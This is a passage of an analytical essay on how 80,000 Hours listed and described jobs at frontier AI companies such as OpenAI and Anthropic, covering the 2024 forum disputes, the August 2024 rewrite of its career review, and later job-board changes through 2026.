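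Cotton-Barratt suggested splitting the board into a section for jobs at organisations that the staff were happy to stand behind and a broader one, perhaps under another name, for any job that might do good. Habryka liked the idea of separate sections, but thought the staff should recommend whichever jobs they judged most impactful and be willing to attach a blunt warning about the employer. He drafted a warning that compared OpenAI to a large tobacco company that someone might join to make its products less harmful, and that recommended against any job there outside security and safety. Cotton-Barratt thought the draft was worded too confidently. He rewrote it to say that helping OpenAI with its mission was "not obviously good" and that the tobacco comparison might be appropriate. Habryka disagreed with parts of this version but called it defensible. Within two days, despite their quite different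 views of OpenAI, they had agreed on a warning far stronger than the one on the board.

Elizabeth, another commenter, thought OpenAI's treatment of its staff was reason enough to remove its listings, because a good employer does not threaten to take back pay that people have already earned. Kaufman called that behaviour terrible but separate from how much good a job could do. He gave the example of important government jobs that pay badly, which a person with savings might still be right to take. Elizabeth replied that low pay is visible in the advertisement, whereas OpenAI had misled people about the terms of their employment and could not be trusted to keep any agreement. Her reply is a good reason to warn applicants but a weaker reason to remove every listing, because applicants who know about the exit terms can weigh them for themselves.

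### Whether a safety label could be trusted

Limiting the listings to safety jobs helps only if the staff can tell which jobs are safety jobs. Raemon tested this on an advertisement for an alignment researcher at OpenAI. It mentioned alignment experiments and a wish to keep powerful AI under human control, but also writing code to train models and pushing "the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish". He thought there was a 60% chance that this was really a capabilities job with some token language about alignment. He asked Barnes how low Barnes's confidence in a role would have to fall before he stopped listing it.

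Barnes gave no figure. He said he already left out some safety-sounding jobs at OpenAI because he was not confident they were focused on safety, and that he increasingly judged jobs by the team they belonged to:

| OpenAI team | Its stated work | Barnes's view |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science | Making AI systems follow human intent even when people can no longer supervise them directly | He was excited for people to join |
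| Preparedness | Tracking and preparing for catastrophic risks from the most capable models | He still thought it good for people to join |
| Safety Systems | Finding new kinds of harm and failure, among other tasks | It depended on the role, and he might need to be stricter |

He did not expect these descriptions to be "straightforward lies", though he thought the teams might lack resources and Safety Systems' work might blend into product development. He said he would turn against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI changed its stated goal to put less emphasis on safety.

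Barnes's tests could show that a team did no safety research, but not that OpenAI was about to abandon it. The superalignment team would have passed both tests. Its stated goal was about safety, and in December 2023 it published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the team lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas. It no longer existed five months after the paper was published.

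Raemon replied that OpenAI's broken promise on compute was direct evidence about how far to trust its written descriptions. He added that a description could mislead without being a lie. A team working on current models might learn things that would help control much more powerful ones, might sincerely but wrongly believe it was doing so, or might use the word "alignment" mainly because it sounded good. He thought outsiders would find these cases hard to tell apart, and that 80,000 Hours had a responsibility to form its own view. He had also accused OpenAI of going back on a policy about military use, but struck this out after Habryka objected that the company had never promised not to work with armed forces.

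On LessWrong, Elizabeth took the most pessimistic position. She counted a role as genuine safety work only if any qualified person in it would advance safety faster than capabilities, and she thought OpenAI almost certainly had no such role. One commenter replied that she might mean either that OpenAI moved safety staff to other work against their will, or that it let them do safety research that was bad or merely improved its reputation. The commenter found the first claim implausible because OpenAI had recently published real safety papers. Elizabeth then revised her view, writing that OpenAI might produce theoretical work that was useful to others but would not slow down enough to make its own products safe.

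She still expected many safety employees to drift towards capabilities work, because the boundary is often unclear and a junior engineer can refuse a manager's requests only so many times. A friend of hers had thought carefully about the ethics of a job at OpenAI and concluded that the work was good. A few months after leaving, the friend was horrified by concerns they had earlier dismissed. This is a single second-hand story, but it fits the warning about social pressure in 80,000 Hours' career review.

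Another commenter put the chance that an OpenAI "safety" job had much to do with existential safety at about 55%, and the chance that it did more good than harm in that respect at perhaps 25%. Even at such odds, keeping the job listed could be justified if the possible good was large enough compared with the possible harm. If the only outcomes were a fixed amount of good and a fixed amount of harm, the good would have to be more than three times as large as the harm given a 25% chance of good, and more than one and a half times as large given Raemon's 60% chance of a capabilities job in disguise. One more engineer may add little to capabilities, so the harm could be small enough in either case. Barnes could have argued this, but he relied on the team descriptions instead.

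### What a listing adds

Nearly everyone qualified for a safety job at OpenAI has heard of the company. Elizabeth therefore asked who would do good work there only because they had seen the vacancy on 80,000 Hours' board. She imagined two readers. Alice learns about the job from the board, but someone who knew so little about the field is unlikely to contribute much. Bob already knows about OpenAI and is hesitating, and the listing persuades him because 80,000 Hours seems to approve. On this view, the listing mainly affects readers who take it as an endorsement, which Barnes said it was not. Elizabeth thought disclaimers might even strengthen that impression, since readers would assume a job must be very good if the staff listed it despite the warnings.

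Barnes did not answer Elizabeth's question in the thread. Kaufman, who had defended the principle of listing good roles at bad companies, conceded that he was not convinced the OpenAI safety listings would improve anyone's plans. He thought they did little good or harm. Elizabeth left security jobs out of her question because a skilled security engineer might never have thought of applying to an AI company.

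Neither of them discussed a third kind of reader, someone who has already decided to apply to OpenAI but may not know which of its many vacancies are useful for safety. A short list could steer that person away from a capabilities job without making the company look any better to them. It would work best if the job board also explained why it left out the other jobs.

A commenter called JackM defended the listings, arguing that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better that the people in them cared about safety. He added that changing the company from inside was very hard, but that success could matter enormously. Raemon agreed that replaceability brought a typical recruit's effect close to zero, but expected it to be slightly negative because OpenAI was good at hiring able people and directing them into capabilities work. He doubted that even someone at the 99th percentile of the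 effective altruism movement had the skill to avoid this, and thought that the few who had it would hear about jobs from people they knew.

Neither side had evidence on what happened to people who found OpenAI jobs through the job board. 80,000 Hours counted placements across the whole board, but nobody can tell from that count whether the recruits stayed in safety work or had any influence.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that ten years of trying to influence AI companies from inside had failed, and that the movement should morally stigmatize working for them. It could not do so while 80,000 Hours advertised the companies' vacancies. His conclusion depends on the stigma working, and he gave little evidence that it would, but he was right that the two strategies conflict. JackM's argument has the opposite weakness, because people who keep taking jobs in the hope of changing a company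 help make it respectable.

### The changes to the warning

Barnes did admit one mistake, over the job board's description of OpenAI. The card described it as a leading company with teams working on alignment, policy and security, and added that it was "currently the subject of news stories relating to their safety work". Peter Barnett, a commenter, thought the last line gave far too positive an impression if it referred to the departures of safety staff. Barnes agreed on 4 July that the note needed to be more concrete. He said staff had added it while events were still unfolding and that he had neglected to change it, "which is my mistake".

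He plainly admitted that one line was outdated. In response to the larger objection, that a listing implied approval of OpenAI, he said only that this "could be a problem" and that he would think about what to do. He continued to defend listing the security and safety jobs.

He replaced the line within a day and revised the text again in August:

| Date | Wording about the jobs | Warning about the company |
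|---|---|---|
| Before 5 July | No statement about which jobs staff recommended | News stories about its safety work |
| 5 July | "We recommend specific positions at OpenAI that we think may be high impact", but not necessarily others | A link to "considerations" about working at a leading AI company |
| 8 August | "We post specific opportunities", with the same caution about other jobs | A link to "concerns about doing harm", and a mention of concerns about OpenAI's HR practices |

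The July version closely followed a suggestion from Barnett, but left out his warning about jobs that increase AI capabilities. In August Barnes also adopted Raemon's proposal to call OpenAI a "frontier" company instead of a "leading" one, because Raemon thought "frontier" gave it less status. Barnes did not adopt Raemon's suggestion that the card tell applicants to judge for themselves whether a role did more good than harm.

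The change from "recommend" to "post" is less of a concession than it looks. It made the text sound more neutral, but staff still chose the jobs because they thought these might have a high impact. The phrase "concerns about doing harm" was a bigger improvement, and Barnes also used it for Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The August card still mentioned neither the broken promise on compute nor the departures, although both directly affect whether a safety researcher can do the job. Barnes said he had kept the text short so that people would notice it and follow the links. This was a reasonable aim, since Linda Linsefors had reported on 24 July that she could not find the disclaimer. But a short warning can still include the most important facts, and Cotton-Barratt had fitted both of these into a four-sentence draft.

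Neel Nanda welcomed the update but thought the link about HR practices led to the wrong article. It went to a Washington Post story about clauses that stopped staff from talking to regulators, whereas he would first warn a friend about the threat to shares they had already earned. He added that OpenAI seemed to have released most former employees from those terms by then. Barnes had found it unclear whether the agreements were still in force, and wanted users to at least know there was something to look into.

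Raemon called the August text an improvement. Barnes thanked him for the prompt and said he suspected they still disagreed on important things. In October 2024, someone asked in a follow-up post on LessWrong what more OpenAI would have to do before 80,000 Hours stopped advertising jobs there. Barnes had not addressed this in July, though he had said what would lead him to stop listing a particular team's jobs.

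## The August 2024 rewrite of the advice on frontier AI companies

While Conor Barnes was revising the job cards in July 2024, his colleagues were rewriting the career review that the cards linked to. He mentioned in Raemon's thread on 4 July that an update was under way, and by 8 August he described the review as newly updated. The new version, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), keeps the original's date. Koehler (2024) shared it on the EA Forum under the same title on 30 August, with a short explanation of the update.

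According to Koehler, 80,000 Hours decided on the update in May, so Raemon's July post cannot have prompted it. The July critics may still have influenced the details. In Raemon's thread, Peter Barnett had asked for the risk of helping to build harmful AI to go at the top of the list of drawbacks, and the new version puts it there. The new version also drops the claim about OpenAI's inclination towards safety, which Raemon had complained was out of date. But the staff may have already planned both changes. They had also heard from Rohin Shah, who opposed Barnett's request, pointing out that the risk was already second on the list and telling Barnett to argue the substance instead of applying political pressure. 80,000 Hours later thanked Shah for feedback on the rewrite.

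### The two versions compared

The old wording below comes from the copy of the review that 80,000 Hours had on its website on 9 May 2024.

| Subject | May 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First advantage listed | "Many roles" could do a lot to reduce risk | "Some roles" could |
| Third advantage listed | A chance to shape the company's approach to governance and security | High pay and prestige |
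| First drawback listed | Strong competition for jobs | The risk of contributing to or accelerating AI that could cause extreme harm |
| Effect of most jobs | Many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, will not be harmful | The "overwhelming majority" of all roles probably speed up AI progress |
| Jobs to avoid without great trust in the company | Some technical work, such as making large models more efficient to train; a milder warning about marketing, commercialisation and fundraising | Research and engineering to make models more powerful, and jobs in business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations |
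| View of OpenAI | "Reasonably inclined towards safety", like Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Has safety teams and policies, but recent events raise specific concerns |
| Basis | A medium-depth investigation with two surveys | An in-depth investigation with three surveys |
| Verdict | "It's complicated" | "It's complicated" |

80,000 Hours changed "many" to "some" less consistently than the table suggests. In the summary just above the list of advantages, it still wrote that many of these jobs could be, or lead to, highly impactful ways of reducing the risk of catastrophe. Both statements can be true if many of the jobs are useful mainly as a step to something else, but a reader who skims the top of the page sees "many" first.

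### Jobs that speed up AI

In the old review, 80,000 Hours had said that broad advances in AI capabilities were probably harmful, but that many capabilities roles would be harmless. It now dropped that reassurance and argued that nearly every job at a frontier AI company brings powerful AI closer, which leaves everyone less time to reduce the risks. Researchers and engineers speed up progress directly, while other staff do so by promoting products, attracting investors or generally making the company more successful. 80,000 Hours called this argument "very powerful".

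In the old review, 80,000 Hours advised readers to avoid certain positions unless they felt "awesome" about the company being a force for good. In the new one, it applies the same condition to the vast majority of jobs. An HR manager considering Anthropic would have found no specific warning in May, but by August 80,000 Hours recommended avoiding such jobs unless the applicant had great trust in the company's leaders and structures. The new list also covers the Anthropic product manager job that Remmelt Ellen complained about in 2023.

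80,000 Hours also became more specific about technical work. It thought that people who train larger models on more data with more computing power probably do the most to speed up the arrival of transformative AI. It considered fine-tuning finished models and building applications less likely to contribute directly, though good products attract investment that can pay for the next, more powerful model. A product engineer could therefore be doing fairly harmless technical work in a job that 80,000 Hours advised most people to avoid. The harm from that job depends on how much of the extra revenue and investment goes into larger models, which the review does not estimate.

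80,000 Hours still recommended jobs that target a specific danger, including technical safety research, some governance work, designing the rules for releasing models safely, and information security. It argued that people in these jobs could reduce risk even if their employer was making the world more dangerous overall, and that they often had better models, more computing power and stronger collaborators than they would have outside the company.

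80,000 Hours accepted that these jobs can also speed up AI. One example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Alignment researchers use it to control models, but it has also made models more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guessed that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk more than it increases it, but noted that people disagree strongly about which research does.

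In the comments on Koehler's post, Yonatan Cale warned that a team with "safety" or "alignment" in its name might still be advancing capabilities, so applicants should look at the particular project. Neel Nanda replied that almost all good safety work advances capabilities in some sense, because an honest model is also a better product. He would ask how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety. Cale also wanted researchers to keep their results private, especially from frontier AI companies. Nanda thought that was unworkable, since safety research only matters if the companies that build the models use it.

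### Replaceability again

The old review did not discuss replaceability, the idea that someone else would do the job anyway, although defenders of these jobs often relied on it. In the new review, 80,000 Hours responded to people who use this idea to excuse harmful work at AI companies. It argued that a person who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate, so they will do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case another willing applicant increases the total work done. 80,000 Hours added that people have a strong common-sense moral reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if it would happen without them.

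These points resemble those in Todd's 2015 article on the subject. But in the new review, 80,000 Hours introduced the argument as something "we've heard", without mentioning that it had once spread the idea itself.

JackM, who had also defended the OpenAI listings in July, commented under Koehler's post that replaceability deserved more discussion. He accepted that a stronger candidate would speed up progress more, but suggested that a safety-conscious one might also work more closely with the safety teams or raise concerns with managers. If those benefits outweighed the harm from faster progress, people worried about AI should perhaps apply even for capabilities jobs, and doing so might matter more at a less reliable company such as OpenAI.

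Whether he is right depends on how replaceable the employee is. Suppose the next-best candidate would do ten units of harm a year by speeding up AI, and a safety-conscious candidate would do eleven but prevent two by cooperating with the safety team. If the company would otherwise have hired the next-best candidate, hiring the safety-conscious one adds one unit of harm and prevents two, a net gain of one. If hiring them adds half a job, which is in the middle of the range Todd once gave, they displace only five units of the other candidate's harm, so they add six units and prevent two, a net loss of four. JackM's suggestion about OpenAI has a further problem, because employees who raise concerns are likely to achieve least where the leaders are least willing to listen.

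80,000 Hours had become less hopeful about changing companies from inside. It still thought an employee could become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a smaller one, but wrote that complaining, whistleblowing or resigning often makes no difference and can backfire. It now said that influencing a company's culture or decisions probably should not be a big reason to take a job. One of the most upvoted replies to Koehler came from yanni kyriacos, who had reported a bullying manager at News Corporation at 23. The company investigated and dismissed the manager, and kyriacos quit immediately afterwards. That dispute was very different from one over AI safety, but it shows that speaking up can be hard on a junior employee even when it works.

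### OpenAI, its rivals and the alternatives

In May, 80,000 Hours had grouped OpenAI with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the new review, it raised two concerns about OpenAI in particular: the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman and the company's treatment of its superalignment team. Altman had seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission would not have bound them, and 80,000 Hours thought this cast doubt on whether the company would reliably put safety first. It also discussed OpenAI's exit agreements as an example of how an employer can restrict people after they leave. Job board users who followed the link to the review could now find much of what the OpenAI card left out.

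80,000 Hours kept its argument that slowing research could make later progress more sudden, because computing power would keep growing in the meantime. OpenAI had used similar reasoning to defend releasing its systems quickly. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours pointed out that Altman was pursuing large ventures to expand computing power, which would make the problem worse. It thought this cast doubt on his sincerity but not on the argument.

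80,000 Hours still did not advise people against working at OpenAI as a whole. Its rule of thumb was to prefer companies that acknowledge catastrophic risks and have teams working on them. This favoured OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, Google DeepMind over Meta. In May, 80,000 Hours had included Meta among the technology companies "worth considering", though probably a worse choice for most readers. The rule is weak because it gives companies credit for public statements and for having a team, and OpenAI had just shown that neither guarantees much. Elsewhere in the review, 80,000 Hours gave the better advice to look at where a company spends its money and what deals it makes. It also warned that a company's employees are a biased source, since people who believe in its decisions are more likely to work there.

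It referred readers to AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on their safety-related behaviour. At the time, Anthropic had the highest score, followed by OpenAI, despite the concerns in the review, and then Google DeepMind. Meta and Microsoft were far behind. The scores could help someone choose between companies, but not decide whether even the best one was good enough to join.

The August rewrite made a much stronger case for working elsewhere. In May, 80,000 Hours had mentioned a doctorate as another route into safety research, and big technology companies and startups as other possible employers. The rewrite had a section on "great alternatives", including the American and British government AI safety institutes, think tanks such as RAND, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and university groups. It also suggested companies that build AI products without bringing transformative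 AI closer, where an engineer could learn machine learning with less risk of doing harm.

80,000 Hours explained that people outside the frontier companies had many more promising options than before. This is a good reason to change the advice even if it was right earlier, since the value of a job depends on the alternatives. The explanation fits the two government institutes, which opened after the original review came out in June 2023, but it does not explain why that review left out think tanks and said so little about university groups, many of which were already well established.

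### What 80,000 Hours kept

Both versions list as an advantage that these companies are "among the best and most robust ways to gain AI-specific career capital". In the rewrite, 80,000 Hours added several disadvantages. An employee with shares has a conflict of interest, and a government or an independent testing organisation might hesitate to hire them later. High pay can also make it hard to leave, though 80,000 Hours noted that it can fund large donations. A commenter, leillustrations, suggested donating at least the difference between that pay and a safety salary elsewhere, to guard against taking the job for the money. 80,000 Hours still thought that for many people the career capital was among the best available for work on AI safety.

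80,000 Hours also still believed that some jobs at these companies were probably among the highest-impact jobs anywhere. In May it had believed this of "many" jobs there.

The new version was milder about who should avoid these jobs. 80,000 Hours had previously listed people who should probably not work at an AI company, including anyone unusually sensitive to social pressure and anyone not ready to leave. The rewrite instead listed the opposite qualities as signs of a good fit, so someone who lacked one of these qualities could more easily treat that as a minor weakness. It also dropped the recommendation to have six to twelve months of savings.

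Pivocajs, another commenter on Koehler's post, worried about this kind of rationalisation. They thought readers could conclude from the summary that a smart and moral person would be fine at these companies, when most people probably give in to the incentives. They proposed adding to "it's complicated" that readers should err on the side of not joining, or that 80,000 Hours would not recommend joining to 95% (an illustrative figure) of those who could get a job. The first addition would have summed up the review better, because 80,000 Hours' default advice for most vacancies was clearly to stay away. The difficult cases were mainly safety jobs and companies that the applicant had unusual reason to trust.

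Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had gone further in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast before the rewrite. Cale quoted him under Koehler's post. Mowshowitz accepted that people could join a company to do real safety work if they had checked that the work would not advance capabilities. But he thought that anyone who shared his view of the danger could not defend taking a job at OpenAI or DeepMind to build career capital while directly helping to create the technology. He thought they could get experience with AI in plenty of other places.

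80,000 Hours moved much of the way towards his position. It dropped its guess from May that it was good to sometimes recommend jobs that could harmfully advance capabilities. In a footnote to the new review, it wrote that it was wary of accepting a somewhat harmful job for the sake of later good, because people can use such reasoning to justify unethical actions. It told readers to try hard to build the skills elsewhere first. But it thought ruling these jobs out completely would be too dogmatic, and it quoted at length the survey respondent who had compared one extra researcher with 6,000 conference authors.

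The advice in the review has changed little since then. The versions on 80,000 Hours' website in March and September 2026 have the same verdict. By then staff had added an item on OpenAI's legal struggle to free its business from the nonprofit's direct control, updated the names of the government institutes, and linked to newer podcasts and blog posts. But the list of leading companies is still dated summer 2024, and the events of 2023 and 2024 at OpenAI are still described as "recent". 80,000 Hours had warned in August 2024 that the article might become outdated quickly.

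### The footnote on Holden Karnofsky

Both versions of the review link to Holden Karnofsky's article on how AI companies can reduce risk. 80,000 Hours first published the review in June 2023. Until at least 9 May 2024, the footnote to that link disclosed only that Karnofsky had co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

The version that Koehler posted on 30 August 2024 has a further sentence disclosing that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a former OpenAI employee, who owns equity in both companies. So 80,000 Hours added this disclosure between those two dates, almost certainly as part of the rewrite. By the September 2026 copy, it had changed only the funder's name, to Coefficient Giving.

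The new sentence matters more to someone choosing an employer than the old one did. Karnofsky's household stood to gain financially if Anthropic or OpenAI did well, and 80,000 Hours cited his article in support of the view that helping such a company succeed could be good for the world. His financial interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it was a reason to check them more carefully, and the review did not disclose it for over a year. The disclosure is still easy to miss because readers have to open a footnote to see it, and the same section of the review credits Anthropic with a safety policy that seems to have influenced its rivals.

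80,000 Hours did not explain why it added the sentence or say that it should have done so earlier. The footnote also covers only the writer of a linked article, not whether the funder's connection to Anthropic could affect 80,000 Hours' own advice.

### How 80,000 Hours explained the change

On the EA Forum, Koehler gave two reasons for the update. Events over the previous year had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about working for these companies, and it wanted to explain why it still thought some people should work for them. On its website, 80,000 Hours wrote only that it had substantially updated the article "to reflect more recent developments and thinking". It did not say in either place that the 2023 advice had been wrong.

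One reader posted an AI-generated summary of the differences on the EA Forum and objected that the tone had shifted significantly without any acknowledgement. This criticism is fair to the note on the website, which could describe almost any revision, but less fair to Koehler, who said that the organisation had become more concerned. However, Koehler also presented the new article as a clearer account of the arguments on both sides and gave its overall view as "it's complicated", as before. Forum readers could learn that 80,000 Hours was more worried without realising that it now advised most people against most of the jobs.

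Events explain the warnings about OpenAI and its exit agreements, and some of the new alternatives. They do not explain the claim that sales, HR and operations staff speed up AI by making their company more successful, or the arguments about replaceability and high pay, which would have applied equally well in June 2023.

A 2023 exchange also suggests that 80,000 Hours changed its mind. A commenter on the original review compared the advice to asking whether people should work at a leading oil company, including in jobs outside renewable energy. 80,000 Hours replied that the comparison was poor because greenhouse gas emissions were harmful, whereas it was "pretty unclear" whether advances in AI capabilities were good or bad in a broad sense. It had been more certain in the review, where it called such advances probably harmful. By August 2024 it considered the danger of speeding up AI a big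 reason not to work at these companies.

In the rewrite, 80,000 Hours therefore mostly revised its advice without admitting the change, and defended its judgment that some people should still take these jobs. Todd was much more explicit in his 2015 correction on replaceability, where he described the earlier claim, called it misleading and apologised. A shorter note of that kind would have been most useful to people who had already taken the jobs. Someone who joined an AI company's operations team in 2023 after reading the old review would have found advice in the new one on staying alert and being ready to quit, but no statement that 80,000 Hours had started recommending against most jobs like theirs.

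## Job listings and public statements in 2025 and 2026

### The decision to focus on AGI

In March 2025, seven months after rewriting its advice on frontier AI companies, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which those companies were trying to build. It thought that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was still time to influence laws and norms. It kept its old articles online but expected to publish very little on subjects unrelated to AI. It also planned to do more headhunting, draw more attention to AI vacancies on its job board and be more selective about other vacancies.

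This decision did not in itself favour jobs at frontier AI companies. In the same announcement, 80,000 Hours gave working at an AI company as an example of a role where someone could accidentally do a lot of harm. It thought people in such roles especially needed to keep applying the ideas of effective altruism. But much AI safety work takes place inside these companies, so steering more people towards AI safety also steers more of them there, unless advisers point them elsewhere.

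Critics on the EA Forum mostly worried about 80,000 Hours losing its broad audience. One of them, Zach, worked on AI full-time but pointed out that 80,000 Hours attracts people through a general interest in doing good. In a survey Zach cited, about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have got involved unless the movement had focused on their top cause. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, agreed that the change could put people off or damage the movement in the long term, but she wanted organisations to act on what they believed.

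Another commenter thought the announcement made the decision look poorly thought through. The head of the web programme replied that she wished she had done more to show that staff had considered the costs. 80,000 Hours defended the decision itself as a bet that was right "ex ante and in expectation", meaning on what it knew at the time.

Later figures suggest that most of the job board's remaining users were mainly interested in AI jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) reports that about 88% of users since the change had clicked only or mostly on AI-related vacancies, and 8% only or mostly on others. These figures leave out anyone who stopped using the board because of the change.

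### The July 2025 exchange

To reach a new audience, 80,000 Hours also started a YouTube channel, AI in Context, which it announced on the EA Forum in July 2025. The channel's first long video was about *AI 2027*, a forecasting group's scenario in which AI might cause human extinction within a few years. The video had 178,000 views by its third day and later passed 800,000.

Geoffrey Miller, who had called for stigmatizing work at AI companies during the 2024 dispute, praised the video but asked why 80,000 Hours still advertised jobs there. He said he saw dozens of vacancies at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others, including some in capabilities work and lobbying. He thought even the safety jobs existed mainly for public relations. Barnes asked which roles he meant, and wrote that "our policy is to not post capabilities roles at the frontier companies". He said staff aimed to list jobs that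 could make a real difference to safety, and wanted to hear about any that were safety jobs in name only. Miller did not name a vacancy in his reply, so his claim about capabilities jobs is unsupported.

The policy was a clear change from 2022, when staff listed some capabilities jobs as a way to build career capital, and from February 2024, when Benjamin Hilton was still defending non-safety roles. Barnes presented it as the current rule and did not say when it had begun or whether the earlier listings had been a mistake.

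A commenter, Jason, returned to the word "handpicked" in the board's slogan, which he thought led readers to expect that every listed job did some good. He argued that if Miller was right about the companies, the best remaining reason to list a harmful job was that a conscientious person would do less harm in it than somebody else. He doubted that a public job board could explain this clearly enough. He compared the situation to one in which somebody who thinks prison work is deplorable encourages others to become guards by presenting the job as a way to advance social justice.

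The job board's manager replied that staff would not list a role they thought was net harmful in the hope that a user would do less harm than the next candidate, because this was "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". Nor would they list a job in which a person could do good only by doing the work badly. 80,000 Hours had used a version of the first argument, about replaceability, in its early years, so the rule was stricter than both its old advice and its old listings.

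His one exception was that he might list a role in which the average recruit would make the world worse if he thought a job board user would make it better. Users typically had a background in effective altruism, though he could not immediately think of a role that fit the exception. But 80,000 Hours had designed its first video for people who did not yet know the organisation or trust its views, and viewers who went from the video to the job board would often lack a background in effective altruism.

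Miller replied that all of this assumed people could eventually align superintelligent AI, which he thought nobody had shown. If they can't, he argued, safety research at these companies only creates false confidence, and he would object to any selection of vacancies. JackM, who had also defended the listings in 2024, thought alignment was possible, perhaps by using advanced AI to help supervise and align its successors. For that reason, he wanted people who worried about the risks to hold these jobs.

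A more practical criticism came from an academic who had worked with OpenAI's policy staff as a co-author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report on ways to hold AI developers to account. In the week the video came out, the academic followed its links to the job board and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The link to 80,000 Hours' advice on whether to work there was much harder to find. Assuming that 1% of viewers considered changing career, the academic expected tens of thousands of people to follow the same route. At 800,000 views, 1% would be at most 8,000 people, so the estimate depended on the video reaching several million views.

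The academic's experience with the 2020 report also raised a doubt about policy jobs, because it suggested that sincere employees can improve a company's reputation without changing how its leaders behave. Working with OpenAI's researchers had made the academic trust the company more, because the researchers supported measures such as protection for whistleblowers. Without the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI's leaders were adding the exit terms that came to light in 2024. The academic thought the joint report had probably made others trust OpenAI more too. All the OpenAI staff who worked on the report had since left.

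The academic also argued that 80,000 Hours had weakened university research on AI safety and governance. It had given people who might have accepted low academic pay on ethical grounds a reason to join companies instead, and funders had lost interest in university work. As a result, fewer independent experts could criticise companies or advise governments. The argument is plausible, but the academic gave no figures, and the companies' salaries and computing power would have attracted many researchers whatever 80,000 Hours advised.

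The proposed remedies were modest. Staff could keep AI company jobs off the top of the board in the week of a big video, mark them as high-risk or put them in a separate category, and direct users to them through the career review. They could even ask users to complete a short questionnaire first, as some investment firms do before selling a risky product. This would also have addressed the weakness in the exception for well-informed users, by checking whether they were well informed. Nobody from 80,000 Hours seems to have answered these suggestions in the thread.

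### Todd's advice and the ageing career review

Ben Todd no longer runs 80,000 Hours, but in May 2026 he published a rewritten edition of the book that shares its name. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast released the same day, he repeated the career review's short answer about jobs at frontier AI companies, "it's complicated". He thought the companies had some of the best teams for technical safety research and were well placed to apply the results, but said outside groups such as Redwood Research had also done pioneering work.

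He was blunter about motives, saying it is very convenient to conclude that the most useful job happens to be at a famous, fast-growing company that pays well, so people who reach that conclusion should question it. He wanted anyone who joined to have a concrete strategy and a reason for pursuing it there. He also suggested that they write down in advance what would make them reconsider, and share this with friends willing to challenge them. This is more useful than the review's general advice to be ready to quit, because standards can slip so gradually that an employee never notices the moment to leave.

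Todd observed that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had quit. People who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years, so he thought most should choose an employer whose mission they share. But he also found it scary to imagine a leading company with nobody worried about safety. It is hard to act on both views, because the companies that most need safety-minded employees are the ones whose missions those employees are least likely to share. Todd thought a few unusual people might manage to work at such a company despite disagreeing with its mission, and that even a small number could make the easiest improvements or raise the alarm.

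He attributed much of the disagreement over these jobs to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who think it very likely and consider safety research hopeless want an indefinite pause, and see joining a company as useless or harmful. This describes Miller well but fits the 2024 dispute less closely, because Raemon objected to OpenAI mainly for its conduct and was less sure about Anthropic.

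Early in the interview, the host, Nathan Labenz, asked Todd how 80,000 Hours had recognised the importance of AI so soon and invited him to mention any views that had not aged well. Todd answered the question about AI but did not name any such views.

Todd did explain how faster progress changes the value of career capital: the sooner the most important years come, the less time people have to use new skills. He said that a year spent becoming 20% more productive would make up for the lost work in roughly four or five years, so it was worthwhile even for someone planning only five years ahead. That slightly overstates the benefit, because four years at the higher rate produce 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of work, compared with 5 without the training. But Todd thought people could often gain more than 20%, and a 50% improvement would give 4 × 1.5 = 6. A year of capabilities work is harder to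 justify than a year of study if it brings dangerous AI closer, because the person then has to make up for the harm as well as the lost time.

The career review does not reflect this change. The September 2026 copy of the version that Koehler shared still has its list of leading companies from summer 2024, and still says those companies might build highly powerful general AI "potentially in the next few decades". It also tells readers that career capital can matter more than direct impact at the start of a career, partly because they will have more time to use it. Yet by July 2026 the job board's manager thought such AI might well arrive within five years.

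The review links to newer pieces, including *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), an essay by a researcher who left 80,000 Hours' largest funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An applicant can therefore find recent arguments through the links but still rely on the review's outdated timescale.

### What the job board lists now

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Recent AI models had improved faster than the job board's manager expected, and he thought experienced people would now do much more good in AI. The board kept junior jobs in these fields because some of the charities teach careful reasoning that could be useful in AI later. It now listed jobs at animal charities mainly for the career capital they offered, which had earlier been its reason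 for listing capabilities jobs at AI companies.

The manager apologised to the organisations affected and admitted that "we could be wrong". He also wrote that the board had "stopped recommending" the jobs it removed. In 2024, the OpenAI card had changed "recommend" to "post", which suggested that a listing was less than a recommendation. The manager's wording makes that harder to argue. The announcement did not discuss jobs at frontier AI companies, though removing other vacancies increases their share of the board.

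In November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 95 vacancies at three of these companies, all under the label "AI safety, policy & security roles only". No other employer with a displayed vacancy count had more than 17. Neither xAI nor Meta appeared on the list of organisations.

| Company | Earlier number of vacancies | November 2026 | Staff's comment on the company's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 33 (July 2024) | 39 | Frontier companies are "gambling with our future" (November 2026) |
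| OpenAI | 30 (March 2026) | 28 | Staff "do not recommend almost any roles" there (March 2026) |
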